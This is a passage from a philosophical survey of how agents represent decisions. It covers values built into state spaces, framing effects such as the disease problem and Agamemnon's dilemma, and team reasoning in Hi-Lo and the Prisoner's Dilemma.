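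The tests differ if "fit" means marking every difference the agent cares about. Suppose Maurice would like a hotel room with a view, but a view would add only 0.2 to the value of Rome. Rome would still be worse than home without cowardice and better than mountaineering. Splitting "Rome" by the view would mark something he cares about without changing any of these choices, so by V(R) it isn't worth any effort. Mamou's account can give the same result, because the extra detail doesn't help Maurice achieve his ends. The instrumental part of the account is therefore closer to expected utility than to a demand for completeness.

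Another difference is that calculating V(R) requires you to weigh your ends on one numerical scale and attach probabilities to achieving them. Judging whether a representation serves your ends can be rougher. A parent choosing between jobs may see at once that a table of salaries is inadequate because it leaves out time with the children. The parent doesn't need to know how many dollars an evening at home is worth. But a rough judgement may not help when two tables each serve a different end better.

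V(R) also leaves open whose utilities to use, while Mamou's account requires the agent's own ends. If the scoring standpoint uses utilities that express those ends, and the agent can compare them, the two tests are the same for practical purposes. But both then depend on what the agent's ends are. Suppose Maurice doesn't really mind being a coward, and only thinks he ought to. Staying at home is then always worth 3. The coarser table averages (3 + 2 + 3)/3 = 8/3, while with the table that has two "homes" he still goes up a mountain and averages 2. To find out which table is better, he must already know whether he minds being a coward, which is the very point on which the tables differ.

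### Values in the way we divide possibilities

Maurice may not be able to settle what he values before he chooses his table. In a separate paper, Mamou argues that even specifying the facts of a decision is not value-neutral for the person making it, which suggests that values enter into every way of setting out a problem. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, goes further, arguing that the way human beings divide possibilities is itself part of what they value.

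Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, and neither her speech nor her feelings suggest otherwise. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still divides days at sunset instead of midnight. These habits affect what she does. Suppose a spicy dish is worth 5 to her and a mild one is worth 1, and that 60% of the meat dishes and 40% of the dairy dishes on a menu are spicy. If she decides only between meat and dairy and then picks any dish of that kind, she will choose meat and get 3.4 on average. If she asked "spicy or mild?" instead, she would choose spicy and get 5.

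Aronowitz uses "state space" to mean the acts and states that an agent distinguishes when planning. The argument uses a model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which acts lead to reward. Reward in this model is a number that the agent receives at a given time, so one can specify it without describing the agent's options. One can therefore ask whether reward alone determines what an agent values, with the state space serving only as a tool for getting reward.

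For some artificial agents, a representation can be evaluated by its consequences. Someone designing a robot to escape from hedge mazes specifies the reward (a large amount for escaping, minus a little for the time taken), the mazes the robot will face, and how much computation each state space would require. The designer can then score each state space by the value of the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for computation, as in Ho's formula, and give the robot the one with the highest score. That state space might be a grid of 100 by 100 squares that leaves out the colour of the hedges. A robot that trims the hedges would need to represent their height, and one that clears the paths would need to represent the weight of the obstacles. Someone who saw only the three state spaces could guess which robot had which job, but only because the designer chose each state space to suit a reward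 that was already fixed.

Aronowitz argues that human state spaces don't have this relationship to current rewards, because they contain information about values that one couldn't work out from the rewards, and because they have other causes that we can identify. Most of the evidence comes from psychological research on how people divide experience into events. Almost everyone marks a boundary when the action moves from indoors to outdoors, whatever their goals. Language also makes a difference. In a 2018 study by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key when they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which French tends to describe with a new verb. Personal history probably matters too, since memories don't always change when a person's beliefs do.

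State spaces can also lag behind values for practical reasons. Each time Masha's values changed, she would have to find a new way to divide up her options and then translate everything she remembered into it. That would take a lot of effort, which would be wasted if she changed her mind again. A designer who fixes a robot's reward once and for all doesn't have this problem.

These findings are good evidence that people don't derive their state spaces afresh from what they currently find rewarding, but less direct evidence about Masha. Aronowitz acknowledges finding no study of whether people's past values still shape how they divide possibilities, and infers that they do from what psychologists know about memory.

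The last step concerns the role of state spaces. If Masha's state space doesn't merely reflect her rewards, Aronowitz thinks the best explanation is that it is part of the basis of her valuing. Caring about someone, for example, partly consists in paying attention to their interests, which requires drawing the right distinctions. Aronowitz therefore describes Masha as ambivalent, because in one sense she no longer cares about separating meat and dairy, but in another she still does. The usual advice would be to update her way of planning. On Aronowitz's view, she could instead reconsider her explicit values, or change both a little. The argument doesn't apply to ideal agents, who have no limits on their memory or computation.

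### Scoring when the values are unsettled

Two more of Aronowitz's examples bring out the difficulty for scoring. Hamza says that he cares about birds and always chooses the option that seems best for them. He is buying windows and compares only single with double panes, though he knows that a visible coating matters more. Suppose the expected numbers of birds that fly into each kind of window and die are:

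| | Transparent | Visibly coated |
|---|---|---|
| Single pane | 15 | 5 |
| Double pane | 14 | 4 |

If half of each kind are coated and the shop chooses for Hamza, asking for double panes leads to 9 bird deaths on average, while asking for a coating leads to 4.5. If the utilities come from his stated concern for birds, he should compare coatings. But if he regularly overlooks what matters to birds, Aronowitz would say that he only partly cares about them, so it is less clear how much the 4.5 deaths should count.

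Zaid is the reverse case. He doesn't care about birds, but his brother does, and after years of planning things together Zaid has come to divide up options as his brother would. Suppose coated windows cost $100 more, and a new table that includes the coating leads Zaid to pay for it, which prevents 10 bird deaths. Using the new table loses him $100 if a bird is worth nothing to him, and gains him the equivalent of $50 if a bird is worth $15. The old and new tables are equally good if a bird is worth $10. According to his explicit values a bird is worth nothing, but his habit of noticing such things suggests that he values birds more than that, without indicating how much. Zaid's two tables therefore differ over a utility, whereas the photographer's differed over a probability. Scoring Zaid's tables by his explicit values would favour the old one without first considering whether the new one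 is evidence of what he values.

One objection is that Zaid's way of dividing options is only a habit. Someone who drives to their old address out of habit after moving house doesn't still partly want to live there. French speakers who notice changes of direction don't seem to value them either. The objection is serious because a distinction that doesn't come from a person's current rewards could come from either a value or mere routine. Aronowitz replies partly that the broader view explains how people can learn to value new things. If only explicit values counted, Zaid would be making a mistake by letting his new habits of attention change what he cares about. Aronowitz thinks these habits give him some reason to do so, though not a decisive one, but isn't sure that this verdict is intuitive. It may depend on how Zaid reacts when he notices the habit. If he would be sorry to lose it, it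 looks more like a value.

Another reply is to score each table by the values Zaid will have after using it for a while. This would allow for learning, but it would also reward tables for making him easier to please. For example, a table that gradually led him to care only about the price of windows would score very well by the values he ended up with.

A more modest approach is to use the score only where the unsettled value makes no difference. If coated windows cost the same as transparent ones, and checking for a coating takes no effort, a table that includes the coating is at least as good for Zaid however much he cares about birds. If the coated windows cost $100 more, he first has to decide whether a bird is worth $10 to him.

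## Framing effects and the choice of a frame

Zaid's two tables differ because one leaves out the coating on the windows. But two descriptions can also state the same facts in different words, and people may still respond to them differently. For example, Gold and List note in *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004) that people judge a piece of beef differently depending on whether it is labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". A frame is the way an agent describes or sees an option, an outcome or a whole game. A framing effect occurs when changing only the frame changes someone's choice or judgement.

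Framing effects seem to violate extensionality, the principle that different descriptions of the same outcome should receive the same evaluation. The name comes from logic, where if Mark Twain was born in Missouri, then so was Samuel Clemens, because they are the same person. Expected utility theory assumes the principle because it gives each outcome one utility, however the outcome is described.

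### The disease problem

The best-known evidence that people violate extensionality comes from an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Two groups read different descriptions:

| | Certain programme | Risky programme | Majority choice |
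|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A: 200 people will be saved | B: 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving no one | A (72%) |
| Second group | C: 400 people will die | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that all 600 will | D (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Each saves 200 people on average, and a reasonable person could choose either. But 72% of the first group chose the certain programme and only 22% of the second group did. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently given the other description.

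Kahneman and Tversky explain this with prospect theory, in which people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose that saving n people has a value of √n and losing n people has a value of −√n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so A is better than B. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so D is better than C. The ranking reverses because the wording changes the reference point.

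### Are the descriptions equivalent?

Anton Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that the description of program A omits what happens to the other 400 people, whereas the description of B covers everyone. When he told participants that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared. David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people understand "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. They may similarly take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case A is better than C. In a commentary, *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (2022), Mandel complains that Bermúdez, who defends some framing effects as rational, addresses only in passing whether the frames are equivalent.

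Such differences in meaning matter, but they probably don't explain the whole effect. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where "at least" is an implausible reading.

They also argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still convey different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that the treatment is better than the usual one. A patient who takes the hint isn't violating extensionality, because the doctor's choice of words is evidence about the treatment.

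In a 2017 experiment, people who read that a basketball player had made 40% of his shots rated him as more valuable than people who read that he had missed 60%. A second group read one description or the other and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read about the shots he made tended to give lower estimates. A third group all read the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated the player as more valuable when the estimate came from someone who had read about the shots he made. What people infer from a frame can therefore be enough to produce a framing effect.

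The disease problem is harder to explain this way. Each version describes both programmes in the same kind of terms, so the wording would have to contain a hint that favours one of them. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that no one has shown that it does.

Kahneman eventually proposed letting the people making the choice decide whether two versions of a problem are equivalent. He and Tversky had reported that people who noticed their conflicting answers wished they were consistent, but gave no figures. In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown a framing effect whether they should treat the two versions alike. Only 69% in one experiment and 47% in another thought they should.

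McKenzie and colleagues gave both versions of a slightly modified disease problem to the same people. The certain programme attracted 71% of them when the description mentioned lives saved and 55% when it mentioned deaths, and about 20% showed a framing effect. Asked how reasonable it is to respond differently, on a scale from −3 to 3, those who had done so gave an average rating of 1.3, compared with 0.1 for the rest. Reading arguments for and against extensionality made almost no difference. (These figures cover only the 53% of participants who answered a comprehension question about the arguments correctly.)

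This is good evidence that many people don't regard their framing effects as mistakes, but weaker evidence that they are right, since people can approve of bad reasoning.

### Conflicting rules

Gold and List explain how someone can show a framing effect without ever accepting a direct contradiction. Suppose an official is inclined to accept two rules:

- A programme that is certain to save some people is better than one that might save no one.
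- A programme that might let no one die is better than one that is certain to let some people die.

Both sound reasonable, but in the disease problem the first favours the certain programme and the second favours the risky one.

In Gold and List's model, the official considers one proposition at a time. If the propositions accepted so far imply an answer, the official accepts it, even when inclined to answer differently. Otherwise, the official follows the inclination. A description in terms of lives saved may bring to mind the first rule and the facts it applies to. These imply that the certain programme is better, and the official stops there. A description in terms of deaths may bring the second rule to mind, and the official reaches the opposite conclusion.

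Gold and List call this path dependence. They show that the order of the propositions can change the official's answer if and only if the official's inclinations are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that some imply one answer and others imply the opposite. An actual framing effect also requires that different descriptions lead the official to consider the propositions in different orders, and whether they do is a question for psychologists.

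Considering both rules wouldn't necessarily help. An official who starts with the first rule will conclude that the certain programme is better, and will then reject the second rule because it contradicts this conclusion. An official who starts with the second rule will reject the first in the same way. The two officials still disagree, even though each has considered both rules. To remove the effect, an official has to decide which rule takes priority when they conflict.

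The model also applies when the question changes but the description of the options does not. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, both with an expected value of $1.40. One had an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1. The other had a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing $0.50. In a casino study, 81% of the people who preferred to play the safer gamble in such pairs put a higher price on the riskier one. Some kept paying to switch between the gambles without playing either. On Gold and List's account, people may be inclined to accept two rules, that a better chance of winning makes a gamble preferable and that a bigger prize does, and the question affects which rule they consider first.

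### When neither option is better

If you prefer one of two options, or are exactly indifferent between them, your preferences are complete for that pair. McKenzie and colleagues think completeness is a poor requirement of rationality. You might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. If the hat costs $15, your values don't determine whether you should buy it. You aren't exactly indifferent either, because then a one-cent discount would be enough to make you buy it. If an attractive description leads you to buy the hat and a dull one leads you to leave it, neither choice is a mistake.

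Values can also conflict. The official may want both to guarantee that some people survive and to give everyone a chance, without having decided which matters more. In Gold and List's model, this official is inconsistent. McKenzie and colleagues would say that the official's values don't rank the two programmes, so neither choice is worse than the other. The two views are compatible if the official's two rules are too strong as stated and only express considerations that an official should weigh.

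McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices that are harmless separately can be bad in combination. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people made two choices, knowing that both would count. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Seeing one choice as about gains and the other as about losses therefore led most people to a combination that is worse for anyone who wants more money, whatever their attitude to risk.

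McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such combinations are common outside the laboratory. But frames can do harm in other ways. In *Seeing What Matters*, Bordalo describes portfolio managers who think of buying shares as "new investment ideas" and of selling them as "raising cash". They put less effort into deciding what to sell than what to buy, and this lowers their returns.

### Agamemnon's preferences

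So far, a framing effect has been excusable only if the frames convey different information or the agent's values don't settle the choice. In *Rational framing effects* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2022), Bermúdez argues that someone can rationally have definite preferences that depend on the frame, even when they know that both frames describe the same outcome.

His main examples come from tragedy. In Aeschylus's play, the Greek fleet can't sail to Troy, and Agamemnon learns that the goddess Artemis will let it leave only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. The case has three steps:

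1. Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice as following Artemis's will, and prefers it to failing his ships and people.
2. He thinks of the sacrifice as murdering his daughter, and prefers failing his ships and people to that.
3. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, meaning that the agent prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different descriptions. Maurice's preferences about his holiday are cyclical in the ordinary sense, because they concern three different outcomes. Oedipus's preferences aren't quasi-cyclical either. He would rather marry Jocasta than stay single, and would rather stay single than marry his mother, but he doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother, whereas Agamemnon knows that his two descriptions are of the same outcome.

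Bermúdez defends the rationality of these preferences by arguing that different frames make an agent aware of different reasons. Agamemnon does have a duty to the goddess and his army, and he would also be killing his child. Someone who saw only one of these would understand the situation less well. A careful decision-maker should therefore be able to look at a hard choice through several frames and think critically about how they differ. If each frame reveals good reasons for a different preference, Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to have both. He applies the idea to self-control and to cooperation, where players can see a game as a problem for "me" or for "us".

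In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (2024), Dohrn doubts that anyone has quasi-cyclical preferences and also doubts that such preferences could be rational. Bermúdez replied in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (2026).

### Trade-offs and reasons

The argument that an agent should consider several perspectives is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the agent should have a separate preference for each one. Weisel and Zultan argue in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (2022) that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Suppose failing his people is worth 0 to Agamemnon, obeying Artemis adds 6 to the value of the sacrifice, and killing his daughter subtracts 9. Considered separately, the obedience is better than failing his people and the killing is worse. But the sacrifice includes both aspects, so it is worth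 6 − 9 = −3, and he should refuse. This is an ordinary trade-off, like buying a comfortable house with a long commute.

A defender of Bermúdez could reply that the aspects don't have fixed values. Perhaps when Agamemnon thinks of obedience, the killing seems less like a murder and more like a terrible duty, and contributes only −4. The sacrifice then seems to be worth 6 − 4 = 2, so he should go ahead. Weisel and Zultan accept that framing can affect behaviour by changing how people perceive an aspect, in cases where the effect can't be decomposed into separate aspects. But this only shows that a frame can change Agamemnon's evaluation. Whether both evaluations are rational depends on whether he has good reason to regard the killing as less bad when he thinks about Artemis.

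The philosopher Francesco Guala objects that Bermúdez describes conflicting reasons, whereas a preference in decision theory is a judgement made after taking all the reasons into account. Agamemnon has a reason to sacrifice his daughter and a reason to refuse, but having conflicting reasons doesn't make him inconsistent. Another commentary similarly treats Agamemnon's attitudes as preferences that hold only other things being equal. Other things being equal, obeying a goddess is better than failing an army, and failing an army is better than killing a child. These preferences are compatible because other things are not equal when obeying the goddess means killing the child.

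Bermúdez could reply to Guala that if the reasons an agent can appreciate depend on the frame, there may be no neutral position from which to consider them all. But Agamemnon seems to appreciate both sets of reasons at once, or he wouldn't find the choice so difficult. He also knows that the two descriptions apply to one act, so he must be able to think of that act without relying entirely on either. He might think of it as what the seer told him to do.

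There is some truth in the reply that a neutral description doesn't guarantee a neutral evaluation. Agamemnon can know exactly which act is in question and still not know how to weigh its good and bad features. But this looks more like having no overall preference than like having two. Mamou defends extensionality along these lines, treating inner conflict as an inability to weigh the consequences of a single action. This account seems better because it explains why Agamemnon hesitates. If he had two definite preferences, we would still need to explain why he doesn't act on whichever one he has at the moment.

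### Frames as objects of choice

The commentary that proposed the "other things being equal" reading also suggests that we could keep extensionality and still count framing effects as rational if we included frames among the objects of choice. An agent would then choose a combination of an act and a way of seeing it.

Agamemnon's two evaluations of the sacrifice can serve as an illustration:

| | See the sacrifice as obedience | See the sacrifice as murder |
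|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice Iphigenia | 2 | −3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Sacrificing Iphigenia while seeing it as obedience and sacrificing her while seeing it as murder are now different outcomes, so they can have different utilities. Extensionality still applies to each combination, so if Agamemnon gives the top left cell a utility of 2, he must do so however he describes that cell. Maurice uses the same method when he splits "home" into staying there with and without cowardice, but here the outcomes differ in how the agent sees the act.

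Agamemnon may not be able to choose the option that seems best in the table, which is to sacrifice Iphigenia and see it as obedience. A walker can't make a stranger look harmless just by deciding to, and Agamemnon may be equally unable to stop seeing the sacrifice as murder. He can try, and if q is the probability that he will succeed, sacrificing Iphigenia is worth 2q − 3(1 − q), or 5q − 3. This is better than refusing only if q is greater than 0.6. If he has an even chance of success, the sacrifice is worth −0.5 and he should refuse.

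The source of the difference of 5 between the two upper cells is also unclear. It may reflect Agamemnon's remorse, which will be terrible if he sees the sacrifice as murder and milder if he sees it as obedience. This is a real difference between the outcomes, and he has reason to care about it. But a drug that prevented remorse would then do just as well as the frame, and whether Iphigenia should die would depend on how easily her father could avoid feeling bad about it. That would be disturbing, and it is far from Bermúdez's idea that frames help people appreciate their reasons.

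Suppose instead that the difference comes from the reasons themselves. Seeing the sacrifice as murder reminds Agamemnon that his daughter will die, and seeing it as obedience reminds him of his duty. But she will die and he will have done his duty however he sees it. Those facts belong in both upper cells and should contribute the same amount to each. The cells should therefore have equal utilities, apart from feelings and other effects of the frame, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Making frames objects of choice doesn't help with this version of the problem.

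The proposal works better for frames that an agent uses as a means to an end. Suppose you are trying to give up smoking. If you think of refusing a cigarette as missing a pleasure, you refuse 20% of the time. If you remind yourself that it would be your twelfth day without smoking, you refuse 60% of the time. Refusing is worth 5 more to you than smoking, and the effort of reminding yourself is a loss of 1. By the same calculation as for any other representation, the second frame gains you an average of (0.4 × 5) − 1 = 1 on each occasion. You value refusing the cigarette equally in both frames, so you satisfy extensionality, and you choose the frame because of what it leads you to do.

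This use of the proposal is explanatory because it identifies a benefit of the frame that we can measure independently. Similarly, a firm could ask its portfolio managers to think of every sale as an investment decision and check whether their returns improve.

In other cases, the proposal only relabels the effect. Someone could account for the disease problem by saying that it is unpleasant to choose program C while thinking about deaths that are certain, or program B while thinking about the risk of saving no one. Suppose an official counts each life as 1 and each of these experiences as −15. With the first description, A is worth 200 and B is worth 185, so the official chooses A. With the second, C is worth 185 and D is worth 200, so the official chooses D. These choices are consistent with extensionality, but only because the new utilities for the experiences were chosen to make them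 consistent.

The relabelling does at least have a consequence that we can test. Because the discomfort is worth 15 lives, the official would choose D over a certain programme that saved 210 people, even though D saves only 200 on average. An official who rejected that choice would show that the figure was wrong. One who accepted it would have consistent preferences, but would be sacrificing an expected ten lives to avoid an unpleasant thought. Satisfying extensionality is a long way from choosing well. (The participants in the original experiment also didn't choose their frame. The experimenters did.)

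Even when the agent can choose a frame, the combinations of acts and frames can themselves be described in different ways. Agamemnon might describe "sacrificing Iphigenia while seeing it as obedience" as accepting his duty, or as hiding from what he is doing. If he prefers that combination to refusing under the first description but not under the second, his preference again depends on the description. He could add frames for these combinations, but he would then need to evaluate those too. The proposal therefore preserves extensionality only for someone who can already value the combinations the same way however they are described. Such a person might be able to do the same for the original outcomes, and would then need to include frames only because of the effects that frames have.

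### Situations the agent values alike

According to Mamou, a framing effect is illegitimate when an agent chooses inconsistently across situations that are evaluatively equivalent, meaning that they don't differ in any way that matters to the agent. This fits the account on which a representation should include the differences that the agent cares about. Mamou doesn't think that extensionality identifies what is wrong with irrational framing effects, and also rejects the view that the fault is an unstable evaluation.

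A choice can fail the test without violating extensionality. Suppose the disease threatens 600 people in each of two towns, and no difference between the towns matters to the official choosing a programme for each. The official reads about lives saved in the northern town and chooses the certain programme there, then reads about deaths in the southern town and chooses the risky one. This doesn't violate extensionality, because the outcomes involve different people and so aren't the same outcome under two descriptions. But if the official prefers certainty in this kind of case, choosing the risky programme in the south is a mistake.

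Under the test, a difference in choices that looks like a framing effect can also be excusable. If the official must announce the programme in the words of the description, "400 people will die" might cause a panic that "200 people will be saved" would not. The official can count that panic as part of the outcome, and so has a reason to treat the two situations differently even though the programme is medically the same.

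As with Herb's shares, a concern excuses a difference only if the agent really has it, so an official can't escape criticism just by claiming to care about the word "die". The test is hard to apply when the agent's values are unsettled. An official who is sure that only the number of deaths matters, and who dislikes risk, can use the test to recognise a bad choice. But Agamemnon can't use it to choose between his two ways of seeing the sacrifice until he decides how much his duty to Artemis matters compared with his daughter's life.

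## Games: choosing whether to reason as "I" or "we"

However Agamemnon sees the sacrifice, he is the one who has to choose. In a game, a situation where the result depends on what several agents do, people can also differ in how they describe who is choosing. Two partners who have to act separately may each ask "What should I do?" or both ask "What should we do?" The unit of agency is whoever they take to be choosing, a single player or a group. It is part of how they represent the game, and changing it can change what they do.

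### Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Team Reasoning*, Karpus and Gold (2016) use two simple games to illustrate the difference. In both, you and a partner choose at the same time and can't communicate. Each cell gives your utility first and your partner's second.

| Hi-Lo | Partner plays Hi | Partner plays Lo |
|---|---|---|
| You play Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You play Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
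|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Hi-Lo, it seems obvious that you and your partner should both play Hi, and in experiments almost everyone does. But standard game theory can't explain why. It assumes that each player maximises their own expected utility, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. You should play Hi if you expect your partner to play Hi, and Lo if you expect Lo. Your partner is in the same position, so to predict their choice, you first have to know what they expect you to do. Both playing Hi and both playing Lo are Nash equilibria, meaning that in either case neither player could do better by switching alone.

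You might try to escape this circle by giving each of your partner's strategies a probability of 1/2, as the photographer did with Paris and America. Hi is then worth 1 and Lo is worth 1/2. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object that a partner, unlike the weather, can reason. If your argument were sound, your partner could follow it too and would certainly play Hi, which contradicts the probability you started with. Equal probabilities may be a fair guess about someone who picks at random, but not about someone you know to be rational.

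In the standard solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each ask "What should I do?" both defect, because each gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Many people find it hard to accept this as the rational result. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports that 40 to 50% of participants typically cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money.

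### How team reasoning works

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning to deal with such cases. A team reasoner works out which combination of strategies would be best for the group and then does their part in it. Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning in steps:

1. You are a member of a group, such as the pair of players.
2. It is common knowledge that each member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
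3. It is common knowledge that each member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one particular combination of strategies gives the group its highest payoff.
5. You should therefore play your part in that combination.

To apply these steps, suppose the group's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs. In Hi-Lo, the pair gets 2 if both play Hi, 1 if both play Lo and 0 otherwise, so you should play Hi. This reasoning isn't circular, because you compare combinations of choices and don't have to predict your partner's choice first. In the Dilemma, the pair gets 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one defects and 1 if both do, so you should cooperate. If the group has only one member, the same steps describe ordinary individual reasoning.

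Team reasoning is different from unselfishness. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, explains Bacharach's distinction between a team reasoner and a team benefactor, who wants the best for the group but still asks "What should I do?" Being a benefactor doesn't help in Hi-Lo, because you and your partner already want the same thing. It is enough to make you cooperate in the Dilemma above, where cooperating raises the average payoff whatever your partner does. But Gold and Sugden give another Dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one defects. A benefactor should therefore cooperate only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too, so two benefactors face the same difficulty as the players of Hi-Lo.

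Some game theorists reject the idea of rational cooperation in the Dilemma. Ken Binmore called it "a wrong analysis of the wrong game", since the payoffs are supposed to include everything that matters to the players, and a player who would rather cooperate must have different payoffs. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what each player wants to achieve when they see themselves as acting individually. Someone who sees the game as a problem for the pair may want to achieve something else. Petersson agrees with Binmore to the extent that a pair acting as one agent isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since it has four options and picks the best. So team reasoning replaces the Dilemma with another game and leaves the standard analysis of the original intact. This leaves open whether the players have any reason to make the replacement.

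### A partner who may not see a team

You may not know whether your partner identifies with the pair. In Bacharach's theory, each player does so with some probability ω, and a team reasoner chooses the plan that is best for the pair, given that players who identify with the pair will follow the plan and the others will defect. In the first Dilemma, a plan to cooperate gives the pair an average of 1 + ω, and a plan to defect gives it 1, so cooperating is better however small ω is. A team reasoner would cooperate even if certain that the other player would defect, because payoffs of 0 and 3 give the pair an average of 1.5, compared with 1 if both defect.

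In Gold and Sugden's version, the pair does worse when only one player defects than when both do. The plan to cooperate is worth 6 − 2ω + 4ω² and the plan to defect is worth 6, so cooperating is better only if ω is greater than 1/2.

Sugden doesn't think team reasoning should require anyone to be exploited. In his version, you do your part only if you have reason to believe that your partner identifies with the pair and will reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that commits each country when it ratifies, but doesn't require it to act until enough others have ratified too. Assurance about your partner might come from a public promise, or from long experience of a custom such as giving directions to strangers.

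### Can the unit of agency be assessed?

Sugden allows that people can choose to reason as a team but denies that the choice can be instrumentally rational or irrational, even if reasoning as "we" leads to better results than reasoning as "I". Instrumental rationality is about finding the best means to an agent's ends, and until you have said who the agent is, there are no ends or preferences by which to judge anything. Gold and Sugden use the same point to explain why reasoning about the Dilemma can lead both to "I should defect" and to "we should not both defect". The two arguments start from incompatible premises about who is acting, and neither premise is a conclusion about the best means to an end.

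Bacharach thought that "we" is a frame that a situation may or may not bring to mind, not something people choose. Whoever evaluates the options is already using one frame or another. He compared the Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, reports Bacharach's view that players are more likely to think of "we" when a game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as both Hi-Lo and the Dilemma do. But in the Dilemma a player may also notice that the other could double-cross them, which makes "we" less likely.

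The philosopher Susan Hurley held that a theory of rational choice should specify which unit of agency to adopt. An individual can recognise that a group they belong to could bring about outcomes they prefer to any they could achieve alone. On Karpus and Gold's reading, Hurley thinks that individuals should adopt whichever unit best serves their personal goals. On this view, an agent can evaluate the unit of agency by its consequences, as it can other parts of its representation of a decision.

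Gold and Colman ask why personal goals should take priority once we accept that groups can be agents too. Game theorists sometimes treat a person as a series of momentary selves with conflicting preferences, such as tonight's self who wants a cigarette and tomorrow's who will regret it. A momentary self makes each choice, yet most people think the whole person's goals matter more. So the fact that individuals make choices isn't enough to give their goals priority over a group's. Hurley might instead appeal to goals that belong to no one in particular, such as the greatest happiness of everyone. But a theory that starts from those goals is a moral theory, and it would still have to explain why a rational agent should adopt them.

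These objections succeed against the claim that instrumental rationality can determine, for every possible agent, which unit it should belong to. They are weaker against someone who already has personal goals and wants to know whether thinking as "we" would serve those goals. That person doesn't have to prove that individuals matter more than groups or momentary selves, just as someone choosing a bus doesn't have to prove that arriving on time is good.

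### Asking which question to ask

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela and his colleagues agree with Hurley that people can rationally switch from "I" to "we", which Tuomela regarded as common sense. Petersson doubts that they can, partly because of an argument by Élisabeth Pacherie. Suppose you and your partner each choose which question to ask before playing the Dilemma. Asking "What should I do?" leads to defecting, and asking "What should we do?" leads to cooperating. The choice between the questions then has the same payoffs as the original game. If you ask which question *I* should ask, the answer is the "I" question, and if you ask which question *we* should ask, the answer is the "we" question. As with the photographer's tables, whichever unit of agency you use to make the choice is the one you end up choosing.

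Petersson also thinks that Tuomela's optimism comes from confusing two kinds of change. You can decide to think about a beehive as a single unit or as thousands of insects, whichever is more useful, because this only changes what you are thinking about. You may be able to do the same with a group. But a team reasoner has to look at the decision from the group's point of view, and that seems more like changing from fear to hope, which people can do only indirectly.

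Tuomela's definition of a "we" intention requires you to intend to do your part in a joint action and to believe that the others will do theirs. In Hi-Lo, two players who expect each other to play Lo can satisfy that definition and still play Lo. So even if you can change what you believe and intend about the group, doing so may not solve the problem. A change of viewpoint would solve it, but you may not be able to make that change by choice.

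The psychological part of this argument is not conclusive. People seem able to ask "What would be best for us?" when someone reminds them to, though they can ask it without being motivated by the answer. Pacherie's argument is harder to avoid, but it assumes that your partner will behave the same way whichever question you ask.

### Browne's objection

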